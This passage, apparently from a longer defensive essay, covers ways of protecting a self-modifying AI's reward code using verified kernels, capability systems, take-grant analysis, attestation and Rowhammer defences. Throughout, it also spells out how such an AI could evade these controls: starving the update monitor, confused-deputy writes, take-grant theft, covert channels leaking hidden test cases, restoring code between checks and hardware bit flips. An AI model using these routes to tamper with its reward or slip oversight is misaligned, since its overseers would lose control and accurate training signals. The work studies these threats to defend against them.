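The theorem does not cover trusted components with full control over others. Sewell and colleagues give the example of a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks and must keep information from passing between the networks. Its router is an untrusted copy of Linux. A small manager program with access to both networks destroys the router and creates a new one each time the terminal changes networks. The theorem limits what the router can do, but the manager needs a separate proof that it does not abuse its access. The update monitor would need one as well, because the theorem cannot ensure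 that a component properly uses the rights the policy grants it.

In their proofs, Klein and colleagues also assume the correctness of the hardware, some hand-written low-level code, the management of caches (small, fast memories that hold copies of data) and the roughly 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. They note that even the best theorem can't guarantee correct behaviour if the processor and memory physically fail. Heiser adds that the specification has to mean what people think it means.

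Two further gaps in the proofs matter for a mind. First, the existing proofs do not rule out that a process could infer secrets from how long operations take. Such a leak might reveal which cases the evaluator uses to test the mind, though it would not let the mind write to its reward code. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work towards a proof that seL4 blocks these leaks on processors with suitable features. Second, the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified, according to the undated blog post *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* Large learning systems run on many processors at once, so their owners might have to put the evaluator and update monitor on a separate, small machine.

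### The cost of verification

Klein and colleagues give these figures for the effort:

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving the C code correct | 20.5 person-years |
| Proving integrity | 7.4 person-months |
| Proving confidentiality | 40.7 person-months |
| Verifying the binary code | 2 person-years |

About nine of the 20.5 person-years went into general methods and tools, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take about six person-years. The integrity proof took little effort because the team could work from the specification instead of the much more complicated C code. The proofs came to 200,000 lines in 2009 and had grown to well over a million by January 2025, according to Heiser.

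Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that students and developers had already found by using the kernel. But verifying the kernel again after a change can take a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it invalidated facts that many other proofs relied on.

AI is reducing the labor needed for formal verification. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including cryptography and the TLS protocol that protects web traffic. Philipp wrote none of the code. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions, and the supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand would have. A similar reduction would bring seL4's 20.5 person-years down to between six months and a year of one person's work.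 This estimate is rough, because the parts of a microkernel depend on each other unusually heavily.

Philipp's proofs nevertheless missed several critical defects. A prover checks only the properties it is given, and choosing them is still difficult. The same limit applies to Stepwise, a method described by gentic.news in which a language model suggests a proof one step at a time and Isabelle, the prover used for seL4, checks each step. Stepwise proved 77.6% of 1,968 theorems from the seL4 project, but people had already decided what those theorems should state.

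Because Isabelle checks every step, nobody has to trust the author of a proof. The owners could let a mind write the proofs about the kernel that confines it. They would still have to understand exactly what the theorems state, since a mind could give a valid proof of a theorem that overlooked one route to the reward code.

### Anderson's requirements and a mind that edits itself

The size requirement is the easiest to meet. OpenSSH's monitor took 900 lines, and people have verified a kernel of 10,000 lines. The requirement does not limit the size of the evaluator, which can be a neural network with billions of parameters, because the kernel can prevent writes to those parameters without analyzing what they compute. Keeping the protected part small as the mind develops is harder. If the mind needs new kinds of input or new ways to propose changes, the update monitor will have to grow, and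 someone will have to verify it again.

The monitor has to be protected from tampering while it is built and maintained, as well as while it runs. Anderson warned that someone building or maintaining the system could plant a back door, and wanted trusted people to produce the security code in a controlled environment. A mind that writes the next version of the update monitor, or maintains its compiler, poses the same risk. Heiser describes a known attack in which a compiler inserts a back door into every operating system it compiles, and into later versions of itself. A proof about the binary would expose such a back door in the code it covers, but seL4's proof does not cover its start-up code.

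The requirement that the system always invoke the monitor is the hardest to meet, because a monitor can mediate only the operations that pass through it. If the mind controls the kernel, it can add the reward code to its own range of memory and write there directly, without sending the update monitor a request. It could also bypass the monitor by controlling a graphics processor or network card, since some of these can write to main memory themselves. The processor's checks do not cover those writes, so a separate device must check them.

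A mind that controlled only the *scheduler*, the part of the system that decides which process runs next, could do a great deal without changing a byte of the reward code. It could give the update monitor no processor time, so that the owners' corrections would never take effect. It could also run the learning rule before the evaluator had finished its latest score. The learning rule would then read the previous reward again, and if that reward was high, the mind could go on collecting it indefinitely. (A mind could also use a learning rule that ignores the evaluator altogether, which no check on writes would prevent.)

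Under Anderson's rule, a mind that controls its own kernel or scheduler is part of the security apparatus, but it is far too large to analyse and constantly changes. The mind must therefore not be allowed to edit its kernel, scheduler or start-up code. Lenat had wanted Eurisko to improve its own control loop, but under this design a mind that found a better scheduler would have to submit it to its owners, as it would a change to its reward code, and they would need a new proof before installing it.

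## Capabilities and who could ever gain the right to write

Anderson's policy table records who may do what at one moment. In most systems the table changes as people and programs create files, start processes and pass rights to one another. A mind that has no write access to its reward code now might gain it later through a series of changes that are each permitted. To rule that out, the owners have to examine both the table and the rules for changing it.

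### The access matrix by column and by row

Computer scientists call the table an *access matrix*. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) gave rules for changing one. A subject that owns an object can give any other subject rights over it. A subject can also copy one of its own rights to another subject, but only if the right carries a "copy flag". A program can therefore lend an untested helper a right without the flag, and the helper cannot pass it on. Lampson noticed that these rules do not let a subject stop a subordinate from cooperating with a third party, for example to cheat on a test.

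Most cells of a real access matrix are empty, so systems store only the occupied ones. Storing them by column gives each object an *access control list* of the subjects that may use it. Storing them by row gives each subject a list of *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that each name an object and give the holder specific rights over it. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the term *capability* in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system.

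The two lists hold the same information, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that the systems built on them behave differently. With access control lists, a program refers to a file by name, and the system checks whether to allow the request. Miller and colleagues call this *ambient authority*, because the program uses its rights without selecting any of them, as if doors opened by themselves for people with permission. In a capability system of the kind they favour, a program can refer to an object only by using a capability for it. A mind without a capability for its reward code could not even address a request to that code.

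Capabilities also allow *attenuation*, which means the holder can derive a weaker capability to pass on, but never a stronger one (*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, 2026). For example, an evaluator that may read and run the reward code could give a debugging tool permission only to read it, and the tool could not turn this into permission to write.

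Taking access back is harder, because nobody else can remove a capability from its holder. Miller and colleagues describe a solution that Redell published in 1974. Suppose the updater, the component that installs new reward code, needs write access for an hour. The owners create two linked programs, F and R, so that whatever the updater sends to F passes through R to the reward code. They give the updater a capability for F and keep control of R. After an hour, they instruct R to drop its own capability for the reward code. The updater still has its capability for F, but neither that capability nor any copy the updater has passed on gives access to the reward code any longer.

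Who could gain the right to write depends on how the system represents capabilities. In some systems a capability is a long secret number, so a mind that found the number in a log would have the right. Most capability systems instead keep capabilities apart from ordinary data, and a program can pass one on only to a program that it already has a capability for. Rights therefore can't move between two groups of programs that start with no connection.

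### The confused deputy

Even if the mind never gains the right to write, it may be able to use someone else's. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, collected statistics in a file in the directory SYSX. The engineers therefore allowed the compiler to write to any file in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

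The engineers could not find a good check to add. Someone might have a legitimate reason to send output to SYSX, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. They added a command that let a program choose between its own rights and its user's, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights. At one point the condition for opening a file contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority and no way to keep them separate. In a capability system, the user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

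An updater could fall into the same trap. Suppose it may write to the reward code, and it also writes a test report on each proposal to a file that the mind names. The mind gives the name of the file that holds the reward code. The updater opens that file with its own rights and replaces the contents with the report. If the report consists of the proposed code and a few comments, the mind has installed a reward function of its choice, and no access check has failed. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a general condition for this kind of attack. If R is the set of permitted pairs, then here

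(mind, reward code) ∉ R, but (updater, reward code) ∈ R.

One remedy is to limit a deputy to the rights shared by everyone in the chain of requests, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* does. The mind has no write access to the reward code, so the updater would have none when acting for the mind. This would block the attack, but also every useful correction the mind proposed. Approved updates would instead have to run on the owners' authority, which their signature could establish.

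The problem becomes harder if the updater is an AI agent that reads proposals in ordinary language. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarize invoices. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent, which has valid credentials, pays. The text of a proposal could mislead an AI updater in a similar way.

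Capabilities would limit what the updater could reach, but not what it wrote there. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if a program may send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the data's content and quantity can prevent a leak. Authorized writes to reward code pose a similar problem.

### The safety question has no general answer

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a subject could ever come to hold a right that it should not have. In their model, a system has a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in the matrix. If they are, it carries out a fixed list of simple operations, which can add or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command for sharing a file might be:

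if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *write* into (friend, file).

A starting matrix is *unsafe* for a right if some sequence of commands would add that right to a cell that lacked it. By this definition nearly every useful system is unsafe, because owners can give their rights away. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommended deleting the trusted subjects from the matrix before testing whether it is safe.

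They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system, by showing that an access matrix can simulate any computer. The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step, a fixed set of instructions uses the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state.

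In the simulation, a subject represents each cell of the tape, and each subject owns the next one, which records the order of the cells. A right that the subject has over itself represents the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell under the head has another right over itself, which represents the machine's state.

Suppose the tape reads W X Y Z, the head is on the second cell and the machine is in state q. The instruction for this situation is to write Y, move left and enter state p. The corresponding command works as follows:

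1. It tests whether subject 1 owns subject 2, and whether subject 2 has the rights q and X over itself.
2. It deletes q and X, and gives subject 2 the right Y over itself.
3. It gives subject 1 the right p over itself.

The matrix now represents the tape W Y Y Z, with the head on the first cell. Another kind of command creates a new subject when the head moves past the end of the tape. At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right that stands for the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state, so no algorithm can always decide safety.

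Restricting the commands helps less than one might expect. If commands cannot create anything, the question becomes decidable, but the general problem is still among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, reports a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo. Safety remains undecidable even if nothing can ever be deleted and no command tests for more than two rights, though it becomes decidable if each command makes only one test. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but thought such systems too limited to be realistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected an error in the proof of how hard that case is.)

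People can still prove particular systems safe despite the theorem. Harrison and colleagues wrote that it should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would have to consider restricted or individual cases. For reward code, this means choosing a small set of rules that people know how to analyse and not letting the mind add new ones.

### The take-grant model

The take-grant model is a set of rules of this kind. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, explains that researchers developed it in response to the undecidability result. It represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Besides ordinary rights such as w (write), there are two special ones, t (take) and g (grant). A subject x can change the graph in four ways:

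- *Take*: if x has t over y, x can acquire any right that y has over z.
- *Grant*: if x has g over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- *Create*: x can make a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- *Remove*: x can give up any of its rights.

In 1977 Lipton and Snyder published a test for graphs that contain only subjects. A subject can obtain a right over z if and only if it already has the right, or a chain of t and g arrows connects it to a subject that does. The arrows in the chain may point either way. A computer can check this in *linear time*, meaning that a graph twice as large takes about twice as long. Objects complicate the condition because they cannot act, so only certain patterns of arrows carry rights past an object in the middle of a chain. The test still takes linear time, however many new subjects and objects the rules might create.

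### A mind, an updater and a maintainer

Consider a graph with three subjects (a mind, an updater and a maintainer) and one object, the reward code. It starts with these rights:

| Holder | Right | Over | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | w | Updater | To send proposals |
| Updater | w | Reward code | To install updates |
| Maintainer | t | Updater | To take over its work if it fails |

Writing to a subject here means sending it a message. The mind can never gain w over the reward code in this graph. To prove it, put the mind and everything it ever creates in one group, and the updater, maintainer, reward code and everything they create in another. At the start, no t or g arrow crosses between the groups, and none of the rules can add the first one:

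- *Create* adds an arrow from a subject to its own creation, which is in the same group.
- *Take* requires a t arrow from x to y, so x and y are in the same group. If x takes t or g over z, then y already has that right, so z is in their group too.
- *Grant* requires a g arrow from x to y. If x gives y t or g over z, then x already has that right, so all three are in the same group.
- *Remove* adds nothing.

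The right to write to the reward code can spread only by taking or granting, so only along t and g arrows. The right starts in the updater's group and can never leave it, however many steps the subjects take, even if the updater and maintainer use every rule they can to help the mind.

Now suppose a designer gives the mind g over the updater, so that it can hand over files along with its proposals. This looks harmless, because g only lets the mind give rights away. But the mind can now gain w over the reward code in four steps, which follow an example of Snyder's:

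1. The mind creates a folder and has t and g over it.
2. The mind grants the updater g over the folder, using the new arrow.
3. The updater grants the folder w over the reward code.
4. The mind takes w over the reward code from the folder.

The third step needs the updater's help, but the maintainer can help instead if the updater refuses to act after the designer adds the arrow. After the second step, the maintainer takes two rights from the updater, g over the folder and w over the reward code. It then grants the folder w over the reward code, and the mind takes that right from the folder as before.

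Snyder counts this as theft because the right's original holder never grants it to anyone. A thief must be able to obtain t over an original holder. In this graph, only the maintainer starts with t over the updater, and no rule can create that right if nobody already holds it. If the designer had left out the maintainer's t over the updater, the mind could have gained w only with the updater's help.

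A t or g arrow in either direction between the mind and the updater is enough to break the proof:

| Added right | Steps | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Mind has t over updater | 1 | Mind |
| Mind has g over updater | 4 | Mind and updater |
| Updater has t over mind | 4 | Mind and updater |
| Updater has g over mind | 1 | Updater |

The same happens if the maintainer gets the take right (t) over the mind, perhaps to repair it. This is an easy mistake, since the people who maintain the updater may well maintain the mind too. Because the test is fast, the owners could run it before every change to anyone's rights and reject any change that connected the two groups. Snyder also shows how to find the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread. When the owners cannot avoid a connection, they could choose the design in which the most subjects must act.

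### Influence without the right to write

Bishop calls a model *safe* if it makes a forbidden transfer impossible, and a system *secure* if it correctly implements a safe model. The proof about the mind and the updater establishes only safety. Security also requires the kernel to enforce the rules correctly, which is the kind of property proved for seL4.

The proof also covers only the rights in the graph. If the mind can read the maintainer's password, it can act as the maintainer, so the graph needs an arrow for that. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* found that, with suitable extensions, the model can expose weaknesses in existing computer systems.

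Even when the graph is complete and the kernel works, the mind may be able to choose what the reward code contains. Bishop uses a separate set of rules to track information that moves without any transfer of rights, as when someone reads a secret document over a colleague's shoulder. Under one of these rules, if x can write to y and y can write to z, information can pass from x to z. In the original graph, the mind can write to the updater and the updater can write to the reward code, so the mind's text can reach the reward code in a single step if the updater passes it on. The mind needs only a rights holder that cooperates, whether because of a bug, deception or a shared aim. The proof is weaker still if the mind is its own maintainer.

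### Confining the components around the mind

Information can also travel by routes that nobody intended. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program and wants to be sure that it cannot send the customer's data to the program's owner. For example, a mind might write a log reader that its human owners then use inside the evaluator. The log reader would have access to the evaluator's hidden test cases. If it could send them to the mind, the mind could learn to do well on only those cases.

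Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories:

- *Storage*, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later.
- *Legitimate channels*, such as the bill for using the program, which its owner has to see.
- *Covert channels*, which nobody designed to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine.

In one of his examples, two programs communicate through files without writing to them. Many systems do not let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The log reader could open a file to signal 1 and close it to signal 0. The mind would try to open the same file for writing and learn the bit from whether it succeeded. The two programs could transmit as much data as they liked by using two more files to signal "bit sent" and "bit received".

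In the evaluator, the reward is a legitimate channel much like the bill, and the log reader can influence it. Lampson thought a sufficiently restricted format could reduce the leak through a bill to "a few bits or tens of bits". But a mind may receive millions of rewards, so leaking even one bit through each could add up to a lot of information.

If the system keeps capabilities apart from data, the mind can't receive a capability for the reward code through any of these channels. It could still use them to receive a password or a signing key, or to send instructions to a component that already has write access. The take-grant graph might show no connection between the mind and that component, because it records rights and not the timing of disk operations.

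Lampson considered total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program, but found it impractical. He instead proposed confining every program that a confined program calls, unless the customer trusts it. He also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. The owners could meet this requirement for the log reader by starting it from a clean copy each time. A mind that learns cannot meet it, so these rules suit the components around the mind better than the mind itself.

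Covert channels take the most resources to close. The operating system may have to slow a program down or add unnecessary disk operations so that nobody can infer anything from the load on the machine. Lampson's less demanding option was to tolerate some leakage and limit its rate.

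## Read-only memory and attestation of the reward code

Capabilities limit who can gain the right to write to the reward code, but some component still has that right, and the mind may find a way to influence that component. The owners could instead keep the code in memory that no running program can write to, though this makes the code harder to correct. They could also accept that someone might change the code, and have the hardware report which version a machine has loaded, but the report helps only if somebody acts on it.

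### Four ways to make code unwritable

The most common protection is a *page permission*. An operating system divides memory into pages, often of 4,096 bytes, and the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each page. If the entry marks a page as read-only, the processor blocks any process that tries to write there. The kernel can change the entry at any time, so the owners can correct the reward code in moments, but a mind that took over the kernel could rewrite it just as quickly.

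A *hypervisor* is software that runs beneath the kernel and lets one machine run several operating systems. It keeps a second table of permissions that the kernel cannot alter, and the processor allows a write only if both tables permit it. A mind in control of the kernel therefore could not overwrite a page that the hypervisor had marked read-only. However, the kernel's table also determines which physical page the processor reads for a given address, so the mind could leave the official code intact and direct the evaluator to another page that held a different reward function. To prevent this, the owners could run the evaluator under a separate operating system that the mind's kernel does not control.

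*Flash memory* keeps its contents without power, and many flash chips have a pin that can block writing. If a physical switch controls the pin, no software can lift the protection, so someone has to go to the machine to correct the reward code.

*Mask ROM* is more permanent still, because the manufacturer builds the data into the chip's circuits and correcting it requires a new chip. Many chips also contain *fuses*, which are bits that can be changed only once. A chip usually has too few fuses to hold a reward function, but they can hold a key for checking the owners' signatures or a minimum version number that rules out old code.

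An attacker cannot restore a blown fuse but may be able to blow more. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) reported a flaw in an NVIDIA chip that lets someone with physical access blow arbitrary fuses. Kate used it to turn a cryptocurrency-mining card with 8 GB of memory into what is effectively an 80 GB A100, a processor for AI data centers.

| Protection | Who can lift it | How the owners correct the code |
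|---|---|---|
| Page permissions | Whoever controls the kernel | Software update |
| Hypervisor permissions | Whoever controls the hypervisor | Software update through the hypervisor |
| Flash with a physical switch | Someone at the machine | Visit to the machine |
| Mask ROM | Nobody | New chip |
| Fuses | Nobody, though others may blow more | Spare fuses or a new chip |

Each step down the table makes things harder for the owners as well as for the mind. De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, note that storing all of a device's code in ROM would easily keep out malicious software but also make legitimate updates impossible. This is a serious drawback for reward code, because the owners are likely to find mistakes in it after the mind starts learning.

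Permanent storage also protects only the stored copy. Most computers copy a program into ordinary memory before running it, and an attacker could alter it there. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes this attack on the code that checks a device. A reasonable compromise is to put a small program that rarely changes in ROM, keep the reward code in writable storage, and have the small program begin a series of checks each time the machine starts.

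### Measured boot

The checks use a *hash function*, H, which turns any amount of data into a number of fixed length, such as 256 bits. Changing one bit of the data gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. The hash of a program can therefore identify it, and engineers call this hash a *measurement*.

In *measured boot*, each program measures the next one before starting it. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's overview of attestation, gives the example of a device whose start-up code, stored in ROM, measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the kernel. The kernel could then measure an application, such as an evaluator.

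No program should be able to alter the measurement of itself. Many computers therefore keep the measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with special registers. Software can't write a chosen value to one of these registers while the machine is running. It can only submit a measurement, which the chip combines with the old value:

new = H(old ∥ measurement).

The symbol ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the register starts at 0, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the measurements of the bootloader, the kernel and the reward code with its parameters. The register then takes these values:

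r₁ = H(0 ∥ m₁)

r₂ = H(r₁ ∥ m₂)

r₃ = H(r₂ ∥ m₃)

Suppose the mind has altered the reward code on disk, so that its measurement is x instead of m₃. The kernel submits x before the altered code starts, and the register then holds H(r₂ ∥ x). The altered code could submit m₃ afterwards to look legitimate, but this would give H(H(r₂ ∥ x) ∥ m₃), which is not r₃. To reach r₃, the mind would have to find a measurement that produces it, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

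If the mind instead altered the kernel to submit m₃ regardless of what it loaded, r₂ would be wrong, because the bootloader would already have submitted the altered kernel's measurement. The same reasoning applies to an altered bootloader, which the ROM would have measured. The chain of measurements starts with the ROM, which nothing has measured, so the trusted computing base includes the ROM and the TPM.

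Measured boot does not stop any code from running, so somebody still has to read the register and compare it with its expected value. *Secure boot*, a related technique, refuses to start code that lacks an approved signature. Many machines use both.

### Remote attestation step by step

If software on the evaluator's own machine made this comparison, a mind that controlled the machine could fake the result. In *remote attestation*, a different machine makes it. Birkholz and colleagues define three main roles, which could apply to a mind as follows:

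- The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself, here the one that runs the evaluator.
- The *verifier* judges the evidence. The owners would run it on a separate machine and give it a list of approved values.
- The *relying party* uses the verdict to make a decision. Here it is the training system, which runs the learning rule and must decide whether to use the evaluator's rewards.

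A check could then proceed in these steps:

1. The verifier generates a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that it has never used before, and sends it to the attester.
2. The attester's security hardware signs the nonce together with the register's value, using a key that neither the mind nor the reward code can read. (Enclaves have attestation keys of their own.)
3. The verifier checks the signature. The manufacturer has vouched that the key belongs to genuine hardware.
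4. The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the register's value is on the approved list.
5. The verifier signs its verdict and sends it to the training system.
6. The training system confirms that the verdict is genuine and recent, and uses the rewards only if the evaluator has passed.

The nonce prevents replay. Without one, the mind could request a signed answer while the reward code was still intact, save it, alter the code and send the old answer at the next check. *Remote Attestation* describes this attack. With nonces, the verifier rejects the saved answer because it contains the nonce from the earlier check.

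A nonce proves that the signature is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may have generated the signed values long before signing them. If an evaluator started in March and the verifier checks it in June, the hardware will sign the measurement from March. Checking the state of the reward code in June requires measuring it again while it is in memory.

### Changes between checks

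Repeated measurements can miss changes made between them. Security engineers call this weakness *time of check to time of use*, because the code that passed a check may differ from the code that runs afterwards. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues studied it in the small, cheap processors that control sensors and appliances. In one of their examples, an attacker reprograms an electricity meter to report false readings, then restores it just before its scheduled check.

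Random timing makes the check harder to predict but still misses most short changes. Suppose checks occur on average once a minute and are equally likely at any moment, regardless of when the last one took place. If the mind replaces the reward code for t minutes and then restores it, the probability that no check falls in that period is e^(−t). Ten seconds is one sixth of a minute, so the probability of catching a ten-second change is

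1 − e^(−1/6) ≈ 0.154,

or about 15%. For a one-second change it is under 2%, and for a one-minute change about 63%. To catch a ten-second change 99% of the time, the checks would have to come about every 2.2 seconds on average.

Ten seconds may be enough to do lasting damage. An evaluator that issues 100 rewards a second would issue 1,000 false ones in that time, and restoring the reward code would not undo the changes the learning rule had made to the mind in response. The 15% figure also holds only if the mind can't detect a check before it starts. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out that malicious software could watch for an incoming request and erase itself before the measurement started, which would make the random schedule useless.

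Checking more often quickly uses up processor time. In one of the paper's examples, a small processor takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second, to measure 4 KB of memory. If the fastest attack needs a million cycles, the gaps between checks must be shorter than that, which leaves less than 22% of the processor's time for its ordinary job. A reward model with 7 billion two-byte parameters takes up 14 GB, and a machine that hashed 2 GB a second would need seven seconds to measure it once.

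De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose continuous monitoring instead. Their design, RATA, adds a small circuit that monitors the signals by which the processor and other devices write to memory. When anything writes to the program, the circuit records the time in a place that no software can alter, and the next measurement includes this record. The verifier compares the recorded time with the time of the last authorized update. An attacker who restores the original program has to write to memory again, which the circuit also records. A second version, which needs no clock, records the verifier's latest challenge instead of the time.

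If the hardware works as specified, such a circuit raises the probability of catching the ten-second change from 15% to 100%, and the length of the change no longer matters. But the circuit doesn't block the write, and the verifier detects the change only at the next check, perhaps a minute later. To handle this delay, the training system could hold each batch of rewards until a check showed that the reward code had not changed since before the batch began.

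RATA's proofs cover small devices that can run instructions only from program memory, so its circuit doesn't monitor writes to data. This would be a serious gap for a reward model, because most computers treat a neural network's parameters as data. A version for reward code would have to monitor the parameters too.

### Approved code and correct code

Attestation identifies the reward code but doesn't show whether the code is right. If the owners had approved the reward function that counts some diamonds twice, it would pass every check. A corrected version would fail until the owners added its measurement to the approved list. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this when they speak of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The list also needs protection, since a mind that could edit it could approve any code.

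A failed check also has no effect unless something responds to it. In the scheme above, the training system responds by discarding the rewards. This is safe only if the mind does not control the training system, because otherwise the mind could ignore the failed check and learn from the rewards anyway.

The mind might also prevent the verifier from reaching a verdict, for example by cutting the network connection. Malicious software can similarly stop a device from restarting to install updates. Birkholz and colleagues describe a remedy in which a timer in protected hardware forces a restart unless fresh attestation results keep arriving regularly. For a mind, the timer should treat a missing result as a failed check and stop both the mind and the evaluator. Restarting would not undo what the mind had learned from false rewards, so the owners would also need a copy of the mind from before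 the last check it passed.

### Rowhammer

Page permissions, hypervisors and RATA all rely on memory changing only when something writes to it. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that this is not always true of DRAM, the main memory of most computers. DRAM stores bits as electric charges in closely packed rows of cells. Reading one row over and over can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called *Rowhammer*. A program that can access only its own memory can therefore change memory it has no permission to access.

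Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules made from 2008 to 2014 and found the Rowhammer problem in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Their later summary, *RowHammer* (2016), calls it a breach of memory protection. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, showed that attackers could use it. One of their attacks flipped bits in the kernel's page tables, which hold the memory permissions, and another escaped from a sandbox.

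The seL4 proofs do not help here, since they assume working hardware and Rowhammer involves no illegal request that a kernel could refuse.

Ten years later, *GPUHammer* (2025), from the University of Toronto, extended the attack to graphics processors, which run most neural networks. It flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card, reducing the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. A reward model on such a card would be vulnerable to the same attack. According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA urged customers to turn on error correction and said that the risk varied with the type of memory, the platform and its settings. Error correction stopped the attack at the time.

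In 2026, two teams went further with attacks called GDDRHammer and GeForge. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that both used bit flips on a graphics card to take full control of the host's main memory. They worked only if the IOMMU, which checks memory access by devices such as graphics cards, was off, as it was by default. GPUBreach, another 2026 attack, also took control of the whole system.

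The Toronto group's next attack overcame error correction. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compared the number of flips that each attack produced on an A6000 with error correction off:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

Another card, the A5000, had more than 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The error correction on these cards repairs a single flipped bit in a small block of memory and detects two, but it may wrongly "correct" three without warning. Across four models of card, again with error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips.

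They then turned error correction on for the A6000. The other three cards were rented and didn't have that option, so The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reports that the attack defeated error correction on all four. The attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error made the card unusable until it was reset. The attack also gave an ordinary program superuser rights on the host. When it used a triple flip, this worked even with the IOMMU on.

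NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research, relayed the new guidance to its members. NVIDIA still recommends error correction, but now combined with using the IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing who shares each card, and using data-center products where security matters most. It says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. OSG added that error correction is not a complete defence and that a driver update alone won't fix the problem.

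The attacker in these experiments was an unprivileged program that could run its own code on the card, and a self-editing mind would often have the same access. A mind with superuser rights could instead change page permissions or replace the reward code. However, Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the cards they tested with HBM, the memory in most large AI processors, or on newer cards with GDDR6, the type in the A6000. The evidence for this threat is therefore strongest for one generation of workstation cards. The simplest precaution is to run the evaluator on a separate machine, because Rowhammer affects only memory near the rows that the attacker can read.

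Attestation would catch some of these changes. A new measurement would reveal a flip in the stored reward code, but the value from measured boot would stay the same. A circuit like RATA's would record nothing, because no write took place. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues explicitly exclude hardware faults from their threat model.

### A wrong score from intact code

An argument from an online forum goes further. Suppose a mind plans by imagining possible outcomes, passing a description of each one to its evaluator and choosing the plan with the highest score. Proper scores lie between 0 and 1, but some description may make the evaluator's hardware use memory in a pattern that causes a fault, so that the evaluator returns 999,999,999. A powerful enough search for high scores could find that description, and the mind would then try to bring about whatever outcome it described. Nobody would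 have changed the reward code, and its hash would still be correct. The fault might affect only a temporary value, such as a running total.

In the same discussion, a critic objected that a mind should look for such faults in its evaluator and repair them, because a future in which the evaluator malfunctions is bad by the mind's present standard. The reply was that the mind would have to think of the danger before its search came across the faulty description. Once it had found the description, the evaluator would rate that outcome above every alternative, including repairing the fault.

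The reply is right about a mind that takes the highest score it finds, but nobody has demonstrated such an attack. Rowhammer requires many reads in a carefully chosen pattern, but a typical neural network performs nearly the same sequence of operations whatever its input. The attack would be more realistic against an evaluator that runs programs written by the mind, for instance to test them, because the mind could then choose the pattern of reads directly. The owners could reject any score outside the proper range, although a false score of 1 would still get through. Evaluating each outcome on two machines that arrange their memory differently would be a better defence, since the same description would be unlikely to cause the same wrong score on both.

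## Running the evaluator in a trusted execution environment

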